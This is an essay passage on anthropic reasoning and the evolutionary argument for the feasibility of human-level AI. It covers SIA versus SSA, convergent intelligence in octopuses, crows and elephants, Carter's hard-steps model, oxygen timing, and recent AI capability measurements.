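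Shulman's slides also include a more familiar case that makes SIA look natural. A radio show tosses a coin and phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 if tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. Nobody disputes that, because you were in the directory all along and might not have received a call. Supporters of SIA think that existing is like getting the call. Critics can reply that you were never waiting to find out whether you would exist.

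### Why SIA makes intelligence look easy

If intelligence evolves on most planets with life (the easy scenario), there are about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there are if it evolves on one in 10^1000 (the hard scenario). Someone who accepts SIA and starts out undecided between the two should therefore consider the easy scenario 10^1000 times more likely. Even if the scientific evidence favoured the hard scenario by a factor of 10^24, the easy one would still be ahead by a factor of 10^976. Shulman and Bostrom remark that an SIA user should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy scenario.

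The absence of alien visitors, which troubled Conway Morris, is weaker evidence that intelligence is rare than it may seem. Interstellar travel could instead be impossible, or civilisations could destroy themselves before they spread. These two explanations allow for many more observers in our position, so SIA favours them heavily, even for someone who initially gave them a probability of only 0.1%.

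However, SIA does not imply that intelligence evolves everywhere. A few advanced civilisations could use most of the available resources to run computer simulations of observers like us, in which case making intelligence more common would add few observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence evolving some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not with its evolution being astronomically hard.

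SIA helps the evolutionary argument by settling a question about biology almost without looking at any biology, and many people would reject it for that reason. It also has the stranger implication that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the world containing infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between SIA and SSA, but they turn to SSA to see what the evolutionary record can show without SIA.

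### Clever animals on other branches

Under SSA, the bias applies only to what our own existence required. If human-level intelligence depends on some innovation, every civilisation will find that innovation among its ancestors, however improbable it was, but is not guaranteed to find it in animals outside its ancestry. The physicist Don Page had already made this point in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007), where he suggested looking at the intelligence that octopuses developed after their line split from ours.

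Echolocation shows how the inference works. Suppose you are undecided between two hypotheses: echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like us, or on all of them. Our evolution didn't depend on echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times more likely than the first.

Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to three groups of clever animals:

- The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and had only a very simple nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, along with memory, visual communication and tool use.
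- Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without any training.
- Our last common ancestor with elephants lived about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its own reflection.

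The octopus is the most informative of the three because it can have inherited so little of its brain from an ancestor it shares with us. Elephants are mammals and inherited much of their brain's basic plan from the same ancestor as we did, so their intelligence is better evidence about the last 100 million years than about how easily such brains evolve in the first place. Crows fall in between, since birds and mammals inherited many of the same types of brain cell.

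An example with invented numbers shows how much we can learn from this kind of evidence. Suppose there was at most one extremely hard step on the way to human-level intelligence, and that four hypotheses are equally likely: the step came before nervous systems, it came between nervous systems and clever animals, it came between clever animals and humans, or there was no such step. If it came between nervous systems and clever animals, our ancestors must have got past it, but other lineages would probably have failed. Suppose that clever animals would then appear outside our line only 1% of the time, but would always appear under the other three hypotheses.

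| Where the hard step was | Before seeing the animals | Chance of clever animals outside our line | After seeing the animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before nervous systems | 25% | 100% | about 33% |
| Between nervous systems and clever animals | 25% | 1% | about 0.3% |
| Between clever animals and humans | 25% | 100% | about 33% |
| Nowhere | 25% | 100% | about 33% |

The last column is each starting probability multiplied by the chance of seeing the animals, then divided by the sum of those products, 75.25%. The probability that there was no hard step rises from 25% to about 33%. The evidence of clever animals almost eliminates one hypothesis but doesn't help distinguish between the other three, and there is still about a two-thirds chance of a hard step somewhere.

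The evidence is more useful for AI than that figure suggests. Engineers don't need to reinvent living cells, so a hard step before nervous systems might not matter to them. On that assumption, an early hard step would make AI no harder to build than no hard step would, and the combined probability of these two hypotheses rises from 50% to about 66%. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point without numbers when they say that convergence is significant evidence if the innovations that matter for designing AI mostly came after the first nervous systems.

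### Luck that the lineages share

Octopuses, crows, elephants and humans all live on the same planet, so any luck in the Earth's geology or the layout of the Solar System helped all of them. Shulman and Bostrom think this luck is unlikely to matter to AI designers, who don't need a planet with few meteor impacts. But because these animals shared it, they count as fewer independent trials. For example, if the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs gave both birds and mammals an opening, crows and elephants owe part of their success to the same accident.

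Luck in the common ancestor is a more serious possibility. All these animals inherited a nervous system, which according to Shulman and Bostrom evolved only once and so could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. That would be a problem for AI if real neurons do something important that computer models leave out. The ancestor may also have had some obscure genetic or physiological feature that made large brains possible much later, just as animals with very different eyes all inherited opsins and the gene PAX6. Shulman's slides list luck in the common ancestor as one of three explanations that fit the evidence from clever animals. The others are that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, and that there was a hard step between clever animals and us.

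This resembles Powell and Mariscal's objection to treating the anole lizards as replays of the tape, but here the selection effect makes a lucky ancestor more than a possibility nobody has ruled out. If human-level intelligence required such luck, we would be certain to find it in our past, and our distant relatives would have inherited it too.

Another caveat is that some animals may behave intelligently using brains that evolution could never extend to human-level reasoning. A chess program, similarly, can beat any human player, but programmers can't easily adapt its methods to other tasks. If an octopus's brain is like this, as it might be, we would learn little about our own kind of brain from how easily the octopus's evolved. In the illustration above, suppose that clever animals with such brains are fairly easy to evolve, so that we would see them half the time even if our own kind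 of brain was extremely hard to reach. The probability of no hard step would then rise only from 25% to about 29%. This caveat would be more serious if Conway Morris was right in his later claim that no living animal except humans reasons about causes.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the second premise, while SSA gives mixed results and "perhaps moderate support". This falls well short of showing that intelligence was easy to evolve. But it does mean that anyone who doubts the premise needs to explain which step required extraordinary luck, and the existence of clever animals makes it unlikely that this step came between the first nervous systems and brains like a crow's.

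### Rerunning evolution on computers

The four-premise argument doesn't depend on how engineers build AI. Shulman and Bostrom also consider a version in which engineers copy evolution directly, by running a program that varies and selects simulated brains until one reaches human-level intelligence. This version also requires the second premise, plus enough computing power to match what natural selection did.

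Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate evolution by counting neurons. The world has about 10^19 insects, and giving each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24 neurons. Other animals might bring the total to 10^25. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS, the usual measure of computing speed) in a very simple model and 1.2 million in a realistic one, and the most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more. They estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOPS. The low end appears to be an arithmetical slip, since their figures multiply to 10^34 even at one operation per second for each neuron, the lowest rate they consider.

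In 2012 the fastest supercomputer ran at about 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that rate would add about 15 orders of magnitude, enough to reach 10^31 but not 10^34. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If the second premise is false, one simulated Earth would not be enough, because the programmers might have to simulate a vast number of planets before intelligence evolved on one of them. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this version of the argument succeeds.

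Awni Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, is more hopeful about using evolution to build AI. He draws directly on Conway Morris, contrasting his view with Gould's, and asks how much of evolution's work a simulation would have to repeat. Multicellular organisms evolved independently at least 25 times, so a good simulation might discover something similar unaided. The merger that produced the complex cell looks much more like a fluke. Hannun places human-like intelligence nearer the second case, since it evolved only once and no other living species seems to be evolving it. But any civilisation will observe at least one origin of intelligence, its own, and the first intelligent species could prevent others from evolving. We might therefore see only one origin even if intelligence evolves easily.

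Hannun also gives a reason to be careful about the third premise: how often something evolves is an unreliable guide to how hard it is to engineer. Flight evolved four times, yet engineers did better by studying aerodynamics than by copying birds. The wheel is simple to design, but he counts only one natural example, the rotating flagellum that bacteria use to swim.

Forecasters have since made more use of estimates of evolution's computation than of the argument about selection effects. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. One of its reference points was the total computation performed over the course of natural selection. Some people treat that total as an upper limit on what engineers would need, which is safe only if Earth was a fairly typical planet. If intelligence evolved on Earth but failed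 to evolve on a huge number of other planets, the computation needed to produce it includes the computation on those planets too.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, covers Shulman and Bostrom's paper in an appendix, among approaches that don't extrapolate from current AI systems. Sarma and colleagues use the paper to show that even a widely cited argument for the feasibility of AI needs careful handling, and they repeat the paper's conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". They also describe the intelligence of octopuses, corvids and elephants as "unbiased evidence". That is too strong, because selection effects can still hide any luck involved in producing the features those animals share with us.

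## Where the views part: the step from clever animals to humans, the timing of evolution, and AI itself

Crows, octopuses and elephants are good evidence that brains well above the ordinary animal level can evolve more than once. But only one living species has gone from roughly a crow's level of intelligence to being able to build a radio telescope, so these animals are little help in judging how likely that last step was. Having only one such species could mean the step was extremely improbable, but there are other explanations.

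### Brains, noses and continents

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver (2007) argued in *Paleontological Tests* that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution. He called the opposing view the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which humans lose speech and apes start farming, riding horses and firing rifles. On that view, there is an "intelligence niche" that other species would move into given the chance.

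Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien civilisations, thought the fossil record of brain size supported this. Harry Jerison, a specialist in fossil brains, had compared animals by encephalization quotient, which measures brain size relative to what is typical for an animal of that weight. Jerison's graph of the past 200 million years seems to show a general rise. Lineweaver replied that Jerison had picked the trait in which humans are most extreme, and that any such trait will appear to rise over time if you follow the ancestry of the current record holder. He sketched a graph of nose length for elephants and got a similar trend. Most lineages that split off from the elephants' kept short noses, just as most that split off from ours kept small brains.

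This is a good objection to the general trend, but Jerison's graph also has exceptions. Birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores all evolved larger brains after their ancestors had separated from ours. Lineweaver attributed this to shared ancestry. He argued that animals that evolved eyes separately had spent about 3.5 billion years as one lineage and only about 500 million years apart, so they had inherited the same tools. Dolphins and humans likewise inherited a head, a small brain and the genes for modifying it. Powell and Mariscal made a similar objection about the anole lizards. But counting years makes the objection look stronger than it is, since most of those 3.5 billion years passed before any animal had a nerve cell. The palaeontologist Giovanni Mussini points out in *Children of time* (2023) that the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates plausibly had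 no brain at all.

Lineweaver is more convincing when he distinguishes having a big brain from developing technology. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope, and an animal that lives underwater and has no hands may never build one.

He also argued that if human-like intelligence were so useful, we should find creatures on separate continents that had evolved it independently, and we don't. In The Conversation's *What biological clocks and geological rocks tell us about life in space*, two astronomers explain why continents make a good test. The supercontinent Pangaea began to break up about 180 million years ago, and the vertebrates on each isolated piece then evolved separately for millions of years. The astronomers had confirmed how long this separate evolution lasted by comparing dates from rocks with dates from DNA. They had not yet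 measured how fast the animals on each continent had moved towards the supposed niche.

The existing evidence is mixed. Australia's marsupials never produced anything like an ape. But the monkeys of South America, which split from those of Africa and Asia more than 36 million years ago, evolved large brains independently. Some capuchins use stone tools and carry them while walking on two legs. Capuchins are far from being a technological species, and their ancestors already had a primate's hands and brain. Still, they are closer to the South American tool-carrier Conway Morris imagined than you would expect from Lineweaver's argument.

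### The first species to arrive

Other technological species may be missing because the first one can spread to every continent and preempt the rest. Suppose the first takes 100,000 years to spread, and a second would otherwise evolve ten million years later on average. The chance that the second appears before the first has spread is then only about 1%. So even if technological species evolve readily by geological standards, the first will usually find clever animals but no other technological species.

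Preemption probably happens elsewhere in biology. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, give the example of bacteria that get energy from light, an ability that evolved at least twice, using different pigments. Modelling suggests that each system is efficient in a different way, so the two can coexist but keep out newcomers that resemble either. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have done something similar by driving other intelligent hominins to extinction. Neanderthals made composite tools, used fire and wore ornaments, but nobody knows whether they could have built a civilisation. Researchers still debate whether humans wiped them out. Neanderthals are also too closely related to us to count as an independent case.

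Lineweaver conceded part of this point. He noted that heads evolved only once, but allowed that animals with heads might have kept heads from evolving again, though he thought this would be difficult to establish. It is similarly difficult to establish whether humans kept other species from taking the last step. Our uniqueness is therefore only weak evidence that the step was hard, but the possibility that we blocked others gives no reason to think it was easy.

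Convergence is evidence that the last step to human intelligence was easy only if other animals have gone part of the way. If a crow's reasoning is a simpler version of ours, crows have covered some of the distance, and we can learn something from that. If Conway Morris is right that no other living animal reasons about causes, no other living lineage has started on the last step. We would then expect to see the same crows and dolphins whether that step usually takes a million years or succeeds on one planet in a million. A real gulf between human and animal minds would therefore remove the evidence Conway Morris once used to argue that the step was easy, though it would not show that the step was hard.

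Mussini argues that humans differ from other clever animals in having cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves on the inventions of the last. The tools of New Caledonian crows vary by region, which hints at a limited form of such culture. If the crows do have it, the gap is narrower than Conway Morris thinks, but only humans have open-ended cumulative culture.

### Carter's argument from our late arrival

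Preemption can't explain why no technological species came before us. Lineweaver asked who occupied the intelligence niche, if one exists, 500 million or two billion years ago. Whichever species arrives first will find the niche empty, but the date of its arrival may be evidence of how hard the niche was to reach.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used that date to argue that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared when the Earth was nearly five billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's lifetime of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to how fast a star burns its hydrogen, so he thought the similarity of the two figures needed explaining. If evolution typically produces intelligence much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it typically takes about as long as the Sun lasts, the match is a coincidence.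 Carter chose a third explanation, that it typically takes far longer, so most planets never produce observers and the few that do tend to produce them after much of the available time has gone.

The argument is usually put in terms of hard steps, which are necessary evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares completing one to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only a dozen.

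If a step's waiting time is much longer than the time available, the chance that it has happened by time t is roughly proportional to t. For n such steps, the chance that all of them have happened is proportional to t^n. Dividing this by the chance of finishing within the whole habitable window, T, gives the probability of having finished by time t on a planet that does finish:

P(finished by t) = (t/T)^n

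If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and we appeared after 4.4 billion, the chance of finishing seven hard steps that early is 0.8^7, or about 21%, so our date of arrival would be unremarkable. With 20 hard steps, the chance would be about 1%.

The model also predicts that the steps will be evenly spaced on average, with an equal gap between the last step and the end of the window. Carter originally thought the Earth would stay habitable for about another five billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later research on the brightening Sun cut that to about one billion years, and he raised his estimate to between four and eight steps. His best fit had six: the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and humans. The fossil dates fit this spacing reasonably well, but that is a weak test, because each date in the model can vary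 by at least as much as the average gap.

Even spacing implies that few hard steps fall in recent evolution, the part that matters most for AI. In the seven-step example, the six steps before the last are scattered at random over 4.4 billion years. There is about an 81% chance that at most one of them falls in the last 600 million years, roughly the era of animals with nervous systems, and about a 4% chance that three or more do.

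However, the waiting times cancel out in the division, so they don't appear in the formula. A step that succeeds on one planet in a thousand would happen, on average, at the same date as a step that succeeds on one in 10^100, counting only the planets where each succeeds. The timing of evolution can therefore limit the number of recent hard steps but not how hard any of them was. A single extremely hard step would be enough to defeat the second premise of the evolutionary argument for AI.

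Mussini uses timing to argue that the step from clever animals to humans was not hard. He counts at least eight groups that evolved social, tool-using intelligence in roughly the last 100 million years: apes, Old World monkeys, New World monkeys, whales and dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots, and octopuses with their relatives. One of these groups produced humans within ten million years of our split from chimpanzees. The speed of that step proves little, because even an unlikely series of changes can be quick when it does happen.

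The time between the first clever animals and the first humans is more informative. By Mussini's figures, it was at most about 100 million years, out of a possible 1.3 billion in which such animals could live on Earth. Under Carter's formula, a single hard step would happen that early only about 8% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the last step was easier than that, but one-in-thirteen coincidences are too common for it to settle the question.

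Newer statistical work covers the whole path from the first life to humans. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping treated the origin of life and the later evolution of intelligence as two random processes, each with an unknown but constant rate. He found odds of 3:2, or a 60% chance, that intelligence is rare. That is only slightly better than even, and it can't show whether the difficulty lay in complex cells, animals or the last step to humans.

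Kipping (2025) returned to the origin of life in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, after other researchers dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. Using that date, he found odds of 13:1 that life starts quickly on planets like Earth, but he gave no new odds for intelligence. He also cited an estimate that the biosphere could last another 1.8 billion years, twice the figure he had used before. By Carter's spacing rule, that would lower the expected number of hard steps from about five to two or three.

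### Waiting for oxygen

Carter found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed us, so he rejected the idea that evolution is quick. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth scientists can easily identify a cause of delay, the lack of oxygen. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and levels settled near today's only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history had passed. People need more than half of today's level to live long-term, and open fires need almost 90%. On this account, we came late in the Earth's history but fairly early in the period when people could have lived on it.

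Mills and colleagues also question whether the proposed hard steps were unique. An innovation can look unique because the other lineages that evolved it died out. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants and algae, and only three such species are known. If they had died out more than a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as evidence of a second origin. An innovation can also destroy the conditions it came from. Life began without oxygen and then filled the air with it, so it could not easily begin again.

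Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the build-up of oxygen to have been likely. If it wasn't, there was still an improbable step, but it was geological rather than biological. Carter considered oxygen in 2007 and thought its rise resulted from a hard step, perhaps the evolution of sex, which led to more diverse life and more buried carbon. He added that if the time available for evolution were counted only from when oxygen became plentiful, the estimated number of hard steps would fall back to one or two.

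His formula gives a similar answer with the dates that Mills and colleagues use. If people could have lived on Earth for the last 400 million years and for another 900 million to come, one hard step in that period would be completed as early as it was about 31% of the time, two about 9% of the time, and three about 3%. The oxygen explanation therefore makes several recent hard steps unlikely but is compatible with one.

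Astronomers may be able to test part of this. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis or the oxygenation of the air was a hard step, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare among Earth-like planets. Finding many of them would support Mills and colleagues, but it would not show how often clever animals become human.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes the challenge as blunting the impact of the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model of expanding civilisations, which assumes hard steps. But Mussini doubts that the environment controlled the pace of evolution once animals existed. Some researchers credit global cooling with the growth of bird and mammal brains, for example, but parrots probably became intelligent before the cooling, and in the tropics. He thinks the number of species grew exponentially, giving evolution more and more chances to produce an unusually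 clever one. Palaeontologists dispute the exponential growth. His graph of rising brain size also ends with three species of *Homo*, so Lineweaver's point about elephants' noses applies to part of it.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, still think some steps were hard, but they propose a different list, conjecturing that the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. Genes, for instance, encode the machinery that reads genes. Both parts have to become established together, which Prokopenko and colleagues argue leaves evolution only a narrow path. If they are right about language, the last step to human intelligence could have been very hard even though so many animals had the other ingredients.

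### AI as direct evidence

When Moravec first argued from evolution in 1976, no machine came close to human intelligence. There is now much more direct evidence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures each system's time horizon, defined as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

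These figures don't show that AI can match every human ability. But what AI systems can do now, and how fast they are improving, is far better evidence about whether human-level AI is feasible than an estimate of how lucky evolution was. The evolutionary argument therefore matters much less than it did when Shulman and Bostrom examined it in 2012.

Conway Morris was dismissive of AI on Mindscape in 2022. While discussing why aliens haven't visited, he mentioned the idea of sending AIs across the galaxy instead of "delicate protoplasm", but doubted that they would be much use "because they don't know how to think". Carroll replied, "Certainly not yet." Earlier, Carroll had said that AI could beat people at chess and Go but lacked a baby's instinct for probing cause and effect, and Conway Morris had agreed.

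The remark was an aside. As a practical judgement it now looks wrong, since a system that can often complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours would surely be some use on a spaceship. Conway Morris could still argue, as he does about crows, that success at a task doesn't prove understanding. He also told Carroll that the brain is not "the seat" of the mind, citing people who turn out to have very little brain tissue. If he is right, the first premise of the evolutionary argument is in doubt, because evolution could have produced the human brain without thereby producing the human mind. But the practical question is whether engineers can build machines that do what human intelligence does, and the recent results are evidence about that whether or not the machines understand anything.

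The success of AI does not necessarily show that intelligence was easy to evolve. People can find a problem easy that evolution never solved, as Shulman's examples of fire and nuclear fission show. Still, AI is some evidence against the most extreme version of the hard scenario. If workable designs for general intelligence were so rare that evolution found one on only one planet in 10^1000, it would be surprising for engineers to get this far within a century of building the first computers. They also did it with artificial neural networks, which improve through many small adjustments and are not close copies of the human brain.

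But these networks had advantages that no animal had. People designed them and trained them on an enormous amount of human writing, including centuries of mathematics, science and recorded argument. If the hard step was symbolic language, as Prokopenko and colleagues suggest, or the cumulative culture that Mussini emphasises, AI systems didn't have to take it, because they learned from what humans produced after taking it.

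The success of AI therefore counts against some explanations of human uniqueness more than others. It makes it less likely that general reasoning depends on one improbable arrangement of neurons. It is weak evidence about how hard language was to evolve, because engineers would have had the same human writing to train on whether language was easy or hard to evolve. A population of artificial agents that developed language and cumulative culture without any human data would be better evidence. That would be closer to replaying the tape of life, although the designers would have to show that they hadn't built the result into the simulated world.
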